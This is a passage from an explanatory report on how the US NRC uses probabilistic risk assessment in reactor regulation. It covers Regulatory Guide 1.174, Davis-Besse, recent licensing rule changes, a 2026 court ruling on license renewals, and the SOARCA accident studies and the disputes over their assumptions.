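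In November 1988 the NRC asked every owner to examine its plant for weak points. The NRC's stated aims included learning which severe accidents were most likely at each plant and, if necessary, changing equipment or procedures to make them less likely. Owners did not have to use PRA, but most did, and the quality of the results varied.

Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) compared risk estimates for plants of the same design. Some events were estimated to be 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway in Missouri than at its twin, Wolf Creek in Kansas. Differences between the sites might explain part of this gap, but its size suggests that the analysts' choices mattered too. The group also objected that Indian Point 3's reported risk was more than 25 percent higher than Unit 2's. This is a weak example, because the two units differ in some details and the gap is much smaller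 than the usual uncertainty.

### What a new requirement has to be worth

The NRC can require whatever it considers necessary for "adequate protection", the legal minimum, regardless of cost. Under its backfit rule, anything beyond that must increase safety substantially and justify its cost. The 1986 policy shaped the guidelines for these tests, although the NRC's staff noted in 2000 that it was not a regulation. Reviewers usually begin by considering how much a proposal would reduce the core damage frequency and how likely the containment is to fail early.

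Suppose a new pump would cut a plant's core damage frequency by 10<sup>-5</sup> per reactor-year. If the plant has 30 years left and an average core-damage accident would expose the population to a combined dose of 1 million person-rem, the pump would avert 10<sup>-5</sup> × 30 × 1,000,000, or 300 person-rem. In 1983 the Commission adopted a trial value of $1,000 per person-rem, which it has since raised. At $1,000, the pump is worth $300,000. If analysts estimate a reduction of only 10<sup>-6</sup>, it is worth $30,000, and the NRC probably cannot require it.

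A low risk estimate can block a new requirement even when nobody has much confidence in it. The ACRS warned in 1986 that such calculations might come to dominate safety decisions.

### Regulatory Guide 1.174

In 1995 the Commission adopted a policy of using PRA more widely, both to improve safety decisions and to remove unnecessary requirements. Regulatory Guide 1.174 followed in 1998. It covers owners who want to change the terms of their license, and it permits small increases in risk:

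| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor-year | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>-6</sup> | Below 10<sup>-7</sup> | Considers the change, usually without a full calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> | Considers it if the plant's totals are below 10<sup>-4</sup> and 10<sup>-5</sup> |
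| Above 10<sup>-5</sup> | Above 10<sup>-6</sup> | Does not normally consider it |

The change must also comply with the regulations (unless the owner gets an exemption), preserve several layers of protection, keep adequate safety margins, and come with a plan for monitoring its effects.

In the earlier invented example, each of two diesel generators fails 1 time in 100, a tenth of those failures disable both, and the grid fails 0.1 times a year. Suppose that only one blackout in ten damages the core, because power usually returns in time, and that the owner wants to test each generator every three months instead of monthly.

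1. Half of the failures come from faults that develop unnoticed between tests. Tripling the interval triples this half, so each generator now fails 2 times in 100.
2. The chance that both fail rises from 0.00108 to 0.002 + (0.018 × 0.018), or about 0.00232.
3. Multiplying by 0.1 for the grid and 0.1 for core damage gives an increase from 1.08 × 10<sup>-5</sup> to 2.32 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per reactor-year. The difference, 1.2 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, is over the limit.
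4. The owner asks for a test every two months. Each generator then fails 1.5 times in 100, and the core damage frequency rises by only 6 × 10<sup>-6</sup>.
5. If one in ten of these accidents causes a large early release, that frequency rises by 6 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. Both increases are in the middle band, so the NRC can consider the request if the plant's totals are low enough and the other conditions hold.

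If the analysts had assumed that the generators always failed independently, testing every three months would have added only 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, and the original request could have gone forward. The decision therefore depended on the estimated share of failures that had a common cause.

Since 2000 the NRC has graded many inspection findings on a similar scale. A finding is green if it raises the core damage frequency by less than 10<sup>-6</sup>, white from 10<sup>-6</sup>, yellow from 10<sup>-5</sup> and red from 10<sup>-4</sup>. Plants with more serious findings get more inspections.

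### Davis-Besse

Critics see PRA partly as a way for owners to escape requirements, and Davis-Besse, in Ohio, is their strongest case. In 2001 inspectors at similar plants found cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner asked to wait until its spring refueling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but let it run until mid-February, partly because of an estimate that the extra risk was small.

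In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The staff's analysis had covered cracked nozzles but not corrosion of the lid. The NRC's precursor program later estimated that the chance of core damage at the plant over the preceding year had been about 6 in 1,000, and the agency graded the finding red.

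GAO concluded in 2004 that the staff's estimate was flawed and too low, but that even this estimate exceeded the levels the NRC generally accepted. A strict reading of the agency's own guidance would therefore have favored the shutdown. The staff erred in calculating the estimate and then in setting it aside so readily.

### Part 53 and the rewriting of the rules

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any reactor design. The staff's drafts of these rules, called Part 53, would have made the health objectives a legal requirement for the first time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance objected that applicants would in effect have to produce a detailed PRA. The commissioners rejected the requirement and let applicants propose their own measures of risk.

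The resulting text, quoted in Reckley's *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations* (2026), requires applicants to use "comprehensive risk metrics" and meet targets acceptable to the NRC. The health objectives are one acceptable choice. Applicants may use a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or both. This flexibility makes sense for a small reactor that could release little radioactive material, but it may make designs harder to compare.

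The NRC staff had developed a simpler option for such reactors. An applicant would have shown that even a bounding accident would give people offsite no more than 2.5 rem in the first year, and would have had less need to estimate how often accidents occur. The NRC removed this option before finishing the rule.

A much broader revision began in May 2025, when President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations. In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page licensing rule. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described the rule as potentially the most consequential in a generation. The same month, the NRC also proposed overhauling environmental reviews (NRC, 2026).

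In September Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, sent it 17 questions. According to their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents are under revision, including radiation protection rules. They asked for the risk assessments behind the changes, the criteria for judging whether new rules protect people as well as the old ones, and the results that would lead the NRC to restore a requirement. The last question matters because Regulatory Guide 1.174 limits the risk added by one owner's request, while these revisions could affect many plants at once.

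### The 2026 ruling on license renewals

The NRC also uses risk estimates when it renews reactor licenses, which last up to 40 years and can be renewed for 20 years at a time. Its 2024 environmental review for renewals found that the impact of severe accidents was "small" at every plant, so the NRC normally does not reassess it for each renewal. Two environmental groups, Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club, sued because they thought the review had neglected aging equipment and climate change.

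At the hearing, Judge Patricia Millett asked how an assessment could be reasonable if it looked at past risk instead of "the risk to come", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear License Renewal Case Hinges on Scope of Future Risk* (2025). The court still upheld the review on July 21, 2026. Garcia (2026), in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote that the NRC had studied future accidents and had reasonably assumed that its maintenance rules would keep failure rates roughly constant. Storms and floods usually added much less risk than earthquakes and fires. Most importantly, the new risk estimates were on average about 120 times lower than the upper bounds the NRC had called small in 1996, and the groups had offered no evidence that aging or climate change could raise the risk that much.

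The judges considered whether the NRC had explained itself reasonably, but did not decide for themselves how large the risk was. Paul Gunter of Beyond Nuclear complained about this in the group's *Court says NRC doesn’t have to factor climate extremes into licensing*.

The margin comes from an appendix to the NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants*, which relies on several generations of risk studies:

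- The 1996 bounds came from accident analyses in the original environmental statements for 28 plants. The NRC extended these to 74 plants using local populations and wind directions.
- The newer estimates come mostly from owners' own studies of whether extra safety measures would be worth their cost. These typically used MACCS.
- Newer PRAs of fires and earthquakes served as a check. The estimated frequency of core damage from fires was about 2.5 times higher on average than in the owners' earlier studies. For earthquakes it was about 70 percent higher, at the third of reactors where the hazard had seemed most worrying.
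- The NRC also compared SOARCA's releases with SST1, the largest release in the 1982 siting study, and found that SOARCA's were generally much smaller and later.

The factor of 120 offers limited reassurance because it compares old upper bounds with new estimates that are not upper bounds, and some of the old bounds were extremely high. The bound for Indian Point was 7.7 cancer deaths per reactor-year, about 100 times the average implied by the siting study and the NRC's 1982 frequencies. Most owners also calculated the harm from internal accidents and then scaled it up for earthquakes and fires. This assumes that an accident caused by an earthquake does no more harm than any other, even if the earthquake has blocked the evacuation routes.

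A few very large values also raise the average. Half of the 72 factors in the NRC's table are 33 or less, and the one for Diablo Canyon in California is only 3. The NRC expects other changes it examined to raise risk four- or fivefold, which would more than offset a factor of 3. Diablo Canyon's estimated risk would still be far below the bounds the NRC accepted for more populous sites, so it might still be described as "small". Anyone who thinks a particular plant is an exception can ask the NRC to waive the general finding, but must show special circumstances at that plant.

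## SOARCA's methods and results

SOARCA, the source of the releases that the NRC compared with SST1 in its license renewal review, began in 2007, according to the NRC. NRC staff and Sandia carried it out together. Chang, Schaperow and colleagues (2012) write in *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* that a major motive was to address "conservative aspects" of earlier analyses, meaning assumptions that made accidents look worse than they would probably be. The main example was Sandia's 1982 siting study. The NRC also wanted to explain accidents better to people outside the agency. It met residents near the two plants in February 2012, before the final report, and later issued a plain-language brochure, *Modeling Potential Reactor Accident Consequences, State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* (2020).

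SOARCA analyzed a handful of accidents in much more detail than is practical in a PRA, which adds up the risks of every important accident at a plant. It took the frequencies of those accidents from existing models. It can therefore show what a particular blackout would probably do, but not how dangerous the plant is overall.

### Choosing the accidents

The NRC chose Peach Bottom and Surry, which represent two common types of American plant and had already been studied in WASH-1400 and NUREG-1150. The team looked for groups of similar accidents with a core damage frequency of at least 10<sup>-6</sup> per reactor-year. It lowered the cutoff to 10<sup>-7</sup> for accidents that would bypass the containment, because a rarer accident can matter as much if it releases more radioactive material.

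Most of the accidents that met SOARCA's frequency cutoffs were station blackouts, typically caused by a large earthquake. In a long-term blackout, batteries and a steam-driven pump keep the core cool for some hours. In a short-term blackout, the batteries also fail at the start, and the core is damaged much sooner. The team also included a few accidents that fell below the cutoffs because they could cause larger releases. One was the failure of the check valves at Surry, which WASH-1400 had estimated at 4 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per reactor-year. SOARCA used 3 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, more than 100 times lower. One likely reason is that the NRC had since required plants to test such valves.

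The analysts simulated each accident twice, with and without mitigation. In the mitigated version, the crew used portable pumps, generators and emergency procedures, many of which the NRC had required after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In the unmitigated version, those measures failed or nobody tried them. With mitigation, most of the accidents did not damage the core. In Surry's short-term blackouts the core still melted, but water sprayed into the containment reduced or delayed the release. The team did not estimate how likely the crew was to succeed, which critics considered a serious gap. All the results below are for unmitigated accidents.

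### What MELCOR does

SOARCA simulated accidents from the start using MELCOR, Sandia's code for modeling what happens inside the plant. NUREG-1150 had estimated releases by multiplying a few fractions.

MELCOR divides the reactor and its buildings into compartments joined by openings such as pipes, valves and doors. It also divides the core into rings and layers. For each short time step, it calculates how much heat the fuel gives off, how much water boils, and how much steam and gas flow from one compartment to the next. The results become the starting point for the next step.

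Once the water level falls below the top of the fuel, MELCOR has to model several interacting processes. The zirconium alloy casing of the fuel rods reacts with hot steam, producing hydrogen and a great deal of heat. That heat speeds up the reaction, so the core can go from damaged to molten quickly. The code tracks the melting fuel as it slumps to the bottom of the vessel, breaks through and erodes the concrete below. It also tracks the hydrogen, which may burn, and the radioactive particles, which may stick to pipes, settle on floors or get trapped in water.

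The analysts then ran each release through MACCS with the site's own population, weather and evacuation estimates. They split residents into groups that would leave at different times, including schoolchildren, hospital patients and people outside the official zone who would leave anyway. They assumed that one in 200 people within ten miles would stay behind.

### A blackout at Peach Bottom, hour by hour

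Bixler, Gauntt and colleagues (2013), in *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses Project Volume 1*, document the Peach Bottom calculations. The unmitigated long-term blackout goes roughly like this:

1. **Start.** An earthquake cuts off the grid and disables the diesel generators. The reactor shuts down. A pump driven by the reactor's own steam keeps the core covered, with battery power for its controls.
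2. **4 hours.** The batteries run out. The pump runs on without control for about another hour and then stops.
3. **5 to 8 hours.** The remaining water boils. A relief valve opens and closes again and again, sending steam into the large pool below the reactor. After hundreds of cycles, it sticks open and the pressure falls.
4. **9 to 10 hours.** The water has dropped far enough for the fuel to overheat and start releasing radioactive material, most of which passes through the pool.
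5. **About 20 hours.** Molten fuel breaks through the bottom of the vessel, spreads over the dry floor and soon melts a hole in the steel containment wall. Gas and particles escape into the surrounding building, where hydrogen burns and forces open panels and doors.

The last step is the failure that NUREG-1150's experts had disagreed about. By the time of SOARCA, analysts expected it if the floor was dry, but they were still unsure when it would happen and how large the hole would be.

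People near the plant have most of a day to leave before step 5, so in the model almost none of them receive a dose from the passing plume. They receive their dose from contaminated ground after they return home.

### How the headline number arises

If this accident happens, the calculated chance that an average person living within ten miles will die of cancer because of it is about 9 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, or 1 in 11,000. The frequency of the accident is about 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per reactor-year. Multiplying the two gives 2.7 × 10<sup>-10</sup>, which rounds to 3 × 10<sup>-10</sup> per reactor-year, or about 1 in 4 billion.

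That is about 7,000 times lower than the NRC's health objective for cancer, 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> a year, but the comparison overstates the plant's safety margin because the objective covers all accidents there, not just this one. The figure is also low mostly because of the accident's estimated frequency, which SOARCA did not calculate. If the accident occurred, a risk of 1 in 11,000 would mean about nine deaths in a town of 100,000 people.

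This table gives the results for the seven unmitigated accidents that damage the core. The last column is the product of the frequency and the conditional risk. The cancer figures are based on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, down to the smallest dose.

| Accident | Frequency, per reactor-year | Release begins | Share of iodine released | Cancer death risk within 10 miles, if it happens | Same risk, per reactor-year |
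|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, long-term blackout | 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 20 hours | 2 percent | 9 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>-10</sup> |
| Peach Bottom, short-term blackout | 3 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 8 hours | 12 percent | 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>-11</sup> |
| The same, but the crew starts the steam-driven pump by hand | 3 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | over 12 hours | 1 percent | 7 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>-11</sup> |
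| Surry, long-term blackout | 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 45 hours | 0.3 percent | 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>-9</sup> |
| Surry, short-term blackout | 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 25 hours | 0.6 percent | 9 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>-10</sup> |
| The same, with a broken steam generator tube | 4 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 3.5 hours | 1 percent | 3 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>-10</sup> |
| Surry, failed check valves | 3 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 13 hours | 15 percent | 3 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>-12</sup> |

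The risk of early death was essentially zero in every case.

The cancer risks vary much less than the releases. The check valve failure at Surry released about 50 times as much iodine as the long-term blackout, but the cancer risk is only six times higher. The main reason is that in MACCS, as in the 1982 code, people stay off land where the dose would exceed a limit, which in Pennsylvania is half a rem a year. A larger release therefore keeps more people away for longer, but raises the dose of those who return by much less. At a conventional rate of about one cancer death per 2,000 person-rem, a risk of 9 × 10<sup>-5</sup> corresponds to an average dose of about 0.2 rem, less than Americans get from natural sources in a year.

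The low cancer risk thus depends partly on people losing their homes for a time. SOARCA did not use MACCS's estimates of how many people would have to move or what that would cost.

### Why the releases were later and smaller than SST1

Under SST1's assumptions, radioactive material starts to escape after an hour and a half, and 45 percent of the core's iodine and 67 percent of its cesium escape soon afterwards. None of the accidents in the table has a release nearly that early or that large. Several physical differences explain the gap.

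The water takes time to boil away, especially if a steam-driven pump runs for the first few hours. In a short-term blackout the delay is much shorter, but the molten fuel still has to get through several inches of steel at the bottom of the vessel.

The containment also holds longer than in SST1. By the 2000s, the NRC had concluded from experiments and analysis that a steam explosion or a spray of molten fuel was very unlikely to break the containment open early. In the simulated blackouts at Surry, slowly rising pressure cracks the concrete, and the building leaks instead of bursting. Radioactive particles have a day or more to settle before the cracks open.

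Much of the radioactive material never reaches the containment air. At Peach Bottom, the pool traps particles as long as the gas flows through it. Some of the cesium bonds chemically to hot steel inside the vessel, and some combines with molybdenum from the fuel to form a compound that evaporates less easily than the form analysts used to assume. Even in the accident with the failed check valves, where the release bypasses the containment, much of the material sticks to the inside of the pipes.

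The tube rupture at Surry releases radioactive material earlier than the other accidents. Hot gas from the core weakens a thin tube in the steam generator, and after three and a half hours material escapes outside through the tube and the steam valves. The release is small because most of the gas goes into the containment. But the evacuation is still under way when the release begins, which helps explain why the cancer risk is three times that of the same blackout without the rupture.

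After the Fukushima accident, the NRC also used these models to study filtered vents for containments like Peach Bottom's. It had declined to require this kind of equipment at Indian Point.

### Uncertainty at Peach Bottom

The 2012 results were best estimates that averaged over many kinds of weather but used a single value for nearly every other input. Between 2010 and 2019, the NRC and Sandia carried out three more studies, one for each plant they had examined by then, in which they varied those other inputs.

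Ghosh, Mattie and colleagues (2014), in *SOARCA Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Long-Term Station Blackout Uncertainty Analysis*, describe the uncertainty analysis for the blackout discussed above. The team picked 21 uncertain inputs to MELCOR and 20 groups of MACCS inputs, with 350 separate numbers in those groups. It gave each a probability distribution, partly by consulting experts informally, then ran MELCOR 900 times with randomly drawn values. Of these runs, 35 failed for numerical reasons, leaving 865 releases to feed into MACCS.

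| Cancer death risk if the accident happens | Within 10 miles | Within 50 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| Single best-estimate run | 9 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| Median | 1 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| Average | 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>-4</sup> |
| 95th percentile | 4 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>-4</sup> |

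The best estimate was on the low side. Within 50 miles, it was less than half the median and not far above the 5th percentile. Iodine and cesium releases were also larger in most of the runs than in the 2012 calculation.

The cause was the relief valve that opens and closes as the water boils. In the best-estimate run, the valve sticks open before the fuel is damaged, which lowers the pressure early and keeps the release flowing through the pool. If the valve lasts longer, hot gas from the damaged core can overheat it and make it stick later, perhaps only partly open. In the worst group of runs, the reactor stays at high pressure until the heat bursts a main steam line. Radioactive material then flows into the chamber around the reactor without passing through the pool.

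Which of these happens depends on how many cycles the valve survives and how far open it is when it sticks from overheating. Ghosh and colleagues call the data on both "sparse to non-existent". A hypothetical valve that fails to close once in 300 cycles on average has a 63 percent chance of sticking within 300 cycles, while one that fails once in 3,000 has a 10 percent chance. Nobody has cycled enough of these valves under accident conditions to say which failure rate is closer.

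Releases also depended on some less obvious factors. They were lower if the molten fuel left the vessel all at once instead of over a long period. A large hole in the containment wall could increase them by letting water surge up from the pool as the pressure dropped. For cancer risk, the most important input was how fast particles settle on the ground, followed by the valve's failure rate and the assumed number of cancers per unit of dose.

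The results still differed widely from the 1982 figures. No release began before 10 hours, and average releases were a tenth of SST1's for iodine and a thirtieth for cesium. When the NRC ran SST1 through the newer consequence model, the cancer risk within ten miles was more than ten times the 95th percentile in the table. An NRC report concluded that the analysis supported the 2012 findings. That is fair for the comparison with SST1, but the analysis covered only one of the seven accidents and did not test whether the models were right.

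It also left the frequency fixed at 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. The conditional cancer risk within ten miles varied by a factor of about 13 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. In NUREG-1150, the estimated frequency of core damage from earthquakes at Surry varied by a factor of more than 1,000 with one of the two sets of hazard curves. A range for the "1 in 4 billion" has to include both uncertainties, and the larger one is probably in the frequency, which SOARCA borrowed.

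### Surry's tubes and Sequoyah's ice

The uncertainty analysis for Surry modeled the short-term station blackout, and steam generator tubes ruptured in some runs, depending on the inputs. The third analysis covered Sequoyah, another NUREG-1150 plant, which the NRC chose because its containment is weaker.

Sequoyah has an ice condenser containment, a fairly small and weak building that relies on baskets of ice to condense steam. The ice does not remove hydrogen, so the plant has electric igniters that burn it off in small amounts before it can build up. The igniters need alternating current, and a blackout disables them. If enough hydrogen then collected and caught fire, it might break the building open within hours.

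*State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses Project* (Ghosh, Osborn and colleagues, 2018) modeled a short-term blackout caused by a severe earthquake, with a frequency of about 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per reactor-year, and assumed that the crew did nothing to mitigate it. Unlike the main calculations for the earlier plants, it also assumed that every bridge within ten miles was unusable, which slowed the evacuation. Of 600 runs with different inputs, 567 finished. In most of these, steam and gas from the concrete slowly raised the pressure until the containment failed, long after the core had melted. In about 13 percent, the containment was still intact after three days, nearly always because the accident came soon after refueling, when the fuel gives off less decay heat.

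Sequoyah's containment failed early in only four runs, or 0.7 percent. NUREG-1150 had estimated an average 12 percent chance of early failure there, but that figure covered all core-damage accidents caused by faults inside the plant, so the two are not directly comparable.

| Sequoyah, cancer death risk if the accident happens | Within 10 miles | 20 to 30 miles away |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>-9</sup> |
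| Median | 7 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| Average | 8 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>-4</sup> |
| 95th percentile | 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> |

These figures come from Bixler, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Sequoyah SOARCA Uncertainty Analysis of a STSBO Accident*. The risk is slightly lower near the plant than farther out because nearby residents evacuate and people 20 miles away do not. Exposure during the emergency accounts for 0.2 percent of the cancer risk within ten miles but 36 percent between 20 and 30 miles. The very low 5th percentiles come from the runs in which the containment held. The time since refueling affected the results most, because it determines both how fast the core heats up and how much radioactive material it contains.

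Only three of the 567 runs produced any risk of early death. Containment failed early in all three, and the risk did not extend beyond two miles from the plant. Averaged over all runs, the risk of early death to someone within a mile was 3 × 10<sup>-9</sup> if the accident happened.

Early containment failure raised the cancer risk about tenfold, but it happened in 0.7 percent of runs, so it added only about 7 percent to the average risk. If it had happened in one run out of ten, it would have roughly doubled the average.

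As at Peach Bottom, the share of runs with early containment failure depended on a valve. The containment could fail early only if a safety valve on the reactor's cooling system stuck open, which sent hydrogen into the building sooner. The available data come from different valves under milder conditions, and experts had not agreed on how to model the valve's failure. The team's draft had produced many more early containment failures, and the number fell mainly because the analysts changed their assumptions about the valve before the final report.

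## The dispute over SOARCA's mitigation credit and cancer figures

Critics distrusted SOARCA before it had any results. When the NRC announced the study in 2007, Farouk Eltawila, one of the agency's research managers, said that the 1982 predictions were too conservative to be useful and that people had often misused them. The antinuclear group NIRS, writing in Nuclear Monitor, concluded that the agency intended to lower the casualty estimates. The NRC also refused to release the study's ground rules, although Gregory Jaczko, a commissioner and later the chairman, repeatedly asked it to.

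*Panic on the 18th Floor?* (Lyman 2011), a Union of Concerned Scientists post, quotes an email from a commissioner's aide who had heard that a new calculation gave 120 early deaths. The aide thought any number above zero would be "suspect". Lyman took this as a sign of political meddling. The email is weak evidence of that, because the aide was only asking what had happened, but it shows which answer headquarters expected. The final report put the risk of early death at essentially zero.

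### Portable pumps after an earthquake

In 2002 the NRC ordered plants to prepare for losing large areas to fire or explosion. The resulting precautions are often called B.5.b measures, after a section of the order. They include portable diesel-driven pumps, portable power for vital instruments, extra ways to lower the reactor's pressure, and procedures for running the steam-driven cooling pump by hand. Plants generally bought one set of equipment per site, although an earthquake could disable two reactors at once.

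The SOARCA team talked through each accident with plant operators and allowed them extra time after an earthquake. In the mitigated runs, the team assumed that everything the operators tried would work.

An NRC regional analyst who visited Peach Bottom in June 2010 was not convinced. Cahill (2010), in *Open Invitation for ACRS Brief on Mitigation Measures 6/21*, an email to colleagues, describes several practical problems:

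- To open one valve, a worker might have to enter a dark, highly radioactive tunnel at 160 °F, climb nine feet up a ladder, hold on with one hand and engage a clutch with the other. Even then, the valve might not move against the pressure.
- The portable pump needed a supply of water that was already under pressure. The earthquake would break the fire main, and a dam failure would drain the pond the plant drew on. The plant had no equipment for pumping directly from its backup basin.
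- Operators would probably not turn to these procedures until the technical support center was staffed, after two to four hours. Cahill understood that the calculations had the steam-driven pump running after about one.

Cahill called the credit for these measures "overly optimistic", but added that they mostly suited the conditions they were designed for.

The Union of Concerned Scientists obtained other internal documents through a Freedom of Information Act request and published extracts in April 2011. *Internal NRC Documents Reveal Doubts about Safety Measures* (Lyman 2011) quotes a July 2010 email about measures such as running the steam-driven pump without battery power. According to the email, these measures "have really not been reviewed to ensure that they will work", and plant owners generally did not count on them in their own PRAs. According to another document, "assuming success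 is speculative" when little is known about conditions after the event.

NRC spokesman Scott Burnell replied that the group had misread a disagreement about methods. In Electricity Forum's *Officials doubt nuclear safety plans*, he says the risk analysts wanted probabilities for their models, while SOARCA examined only what would happen if the measures succeeded or failed. He adds that the analysts "were not challenging the measures themselves". Burnell describes SOARCA's design fairly, but Cahill clearly was challenging the measures. The SOARCA team reviewed the manual pump procedures at the plants that summer but never estimated how likely the procedures were to succeed.

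This objection mostly doesn't apply to the unmitigated runs, because their accident frequencies and cancer risks were calculated as if nobody used the post-2001 equipment. The main results would therefore stand even if that equipment were useless. The one partial exception is the "unmitigated" blackout at Peach Bottom in which the crew starts the steam-driven pump by hand. The NRC allowed this step because the plant's owner had added it to its procedures, and the agency also published the results without the manual start.

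The unmitigated runs cannot show how much safer the new equipment made the plants. The long-term blackout at Peach Bottom would damage the core a tenth as often if crews succeeded in using the equipment nine times out of ten, but half as often if they succeeded half the time. SOARCA gives no basis for choosing between these success rates.

At Surry, mitigation did not always help much, even when it was assumed to succeed. In the blackout with a broken steam generator tube, Chang and colleagues report that it lowered the conditional cancer risk only from 3.2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> to 2.8 × 10<sup>-4</sup>. In the same blackout without the broken tube, the calculation showed the containment failing after about 66 hours despite the crew's efforts. The report's table nevertheless lists "No Containment Failure", because the team expected more equipment to arrive from elsewhere and be working within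 48 hours. That is plausible, but an earthquake could disrupt this step too.

### What the frequency cutoff removed

SOARCA left out most accidents below its cutoffs of 10<sup>-6</sup> or 10<sup>-7</sup> per reactor-year. It also left out accidents at several reactors at once, accidents during shutdown, accidents in spent fuel pools, and deliberate attacks, regardless of their frequency. It excluded earthquakes strong enough to break the containment and damage the core at the same time, because the team thought nobody could yet estimate the size of the hole in the containment.

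In *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Project*, a 2008 letter to the NRC chairman, the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected to the cutoff. The committee wrote that in modern PRAs, the accidents that do most of the harm outside a plant are not necessarily the ones that most often damage the core.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A blackout occurs 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup> times per reactor-year and does one unit of harm. Ten other accidents each occur 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> times per reactor-year and each do ten units of harm. Those ten account for 14 percent of the core damage frequency but 63 percent of the expected harm, and the cutoff would exclude them all. The committee wanted a full Level 3 PRA of both plants before the NRC extended SOARCA to others.

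The staff answered in a letter that SOARCA "was not meant to be a risk study". It offered to look for existing Level 3 studies that might "clarify" the method. Nourbakhsh, who worked for the committee, forwarded the letter to its members in *Latest EDO Response on SOARCA* (2008) and pointed out that clarifying a method is very different from benchmarking it.

The commissioners were divided. Jaczko supported the committee, while Peter Lyons suggested doing a separate Level 3 study of one plant later. Dale Klein, then the chairman, wanted to finish SOARCA first and ask outside reviewers whether a Level 3 study was needed. In its September 2008 reply to its staff, the Commission put that question to the reviewers.

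SOARCA had eleven peer reviewers, according to *Peer Review of the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analysis (SOARCA) Project* (Canavan, Clément and colleagues, 2010). Seven worked for consulting or engineering firms, one of which had helped with the owners' study of Indian Point. The others came from two universities, a French government institute and EPRI. None came from a group critical of nuclear power. Each wrote a separate assessment and the group did not seek a consensus, so there is no joint verdict like the Lewis Committee's. The uncertainty analysis was outside their remit, though several wanted to discuss it. Ken Canavan of EPRI thought SOARCA had largely met its goals, but warned that several of the rarer accidents might together add to the risk and have worse consequences than those it had studied.

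The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards returned to the subject in *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Project* (2012). It called the work "a major step forward" in modeling accidents, but said it was unclear what fraction of the risk the study had captured, even at these two plants. Neither plant had a modern PRA for earthquakes, so the frequencies of the earthquake-driven blackouts were based on expert judgment. The committee also objected to a line in the NRC's brochure saying that SOARCA "includes the important scenarios", but the final report, published six months later, contains the same words.

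The committee was right that SOARCA cannot give a plant's total risk. But the omitted accidents are unlikely to raise either plant's risk above the NRC's very lenient health objective for cancer. Even if they gave people within ten miles a 1 in 100 chance of dying of cancer, some 30 times the highest risk in SOARCA's main results, they would have to happen about once in 5,000 reactor-years to reach the objective. The omissions matter much more for a figure like "1 in 4 billion", which covers only one accident.

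### Why the NRC stopped reporting total deaths

Earlier studies published the total number of cancer deaths an accident would cause. The NRC first planned to do the same in SOARCA, but the final report gives no totals. Lyman reports that in 2007 the staff had a preliminary total of 25 deaths for the unmitigated long-term blackout at Peach Bottom, compared with 2,700 for the plant in the 1982 study.

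*State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* (Reyes, 2008), a staff paper also known as SECY-08-0029, gave the commissioners six options that differed mainly in how they treated low doses. The linear no-threshold model counts every dose, however small, while the alternatives ignore doses below some threshold. One threshold came from the Health Physics Society, a professional body, which advised against calculating risks below 5 rem in a year or 10 rem in a lifetime. Another was 0.01 rem a year, a dose that international agencies considered trivial.

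The staff conceded that no specific evidence about how cancer starts supported either the linear model or any particular threshold. The US National Academies considered the evidence consistent with the linear model. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which recommends radiation standards, warned against adding up trivial doses across large populations to predict deaths.

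The staff recommended reporting an average person's chance of dying of cancer if the accident happened, for people within 10, 50 and 100 miles, which would be easy to compare with the ordinary risk of cancer. Advocacy groups had often quoted only the worst and least likely results of the 1982 study, and the staff wanted to avoid a repeat. A marked-up draft of the paper (Reyes, *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses*) is franker. Some of the staff worried about presenting large death counts produced by summing very small doses. The draft also predicted that if the NRC left out low doses or distant people, many would accuse the government of withholding information.

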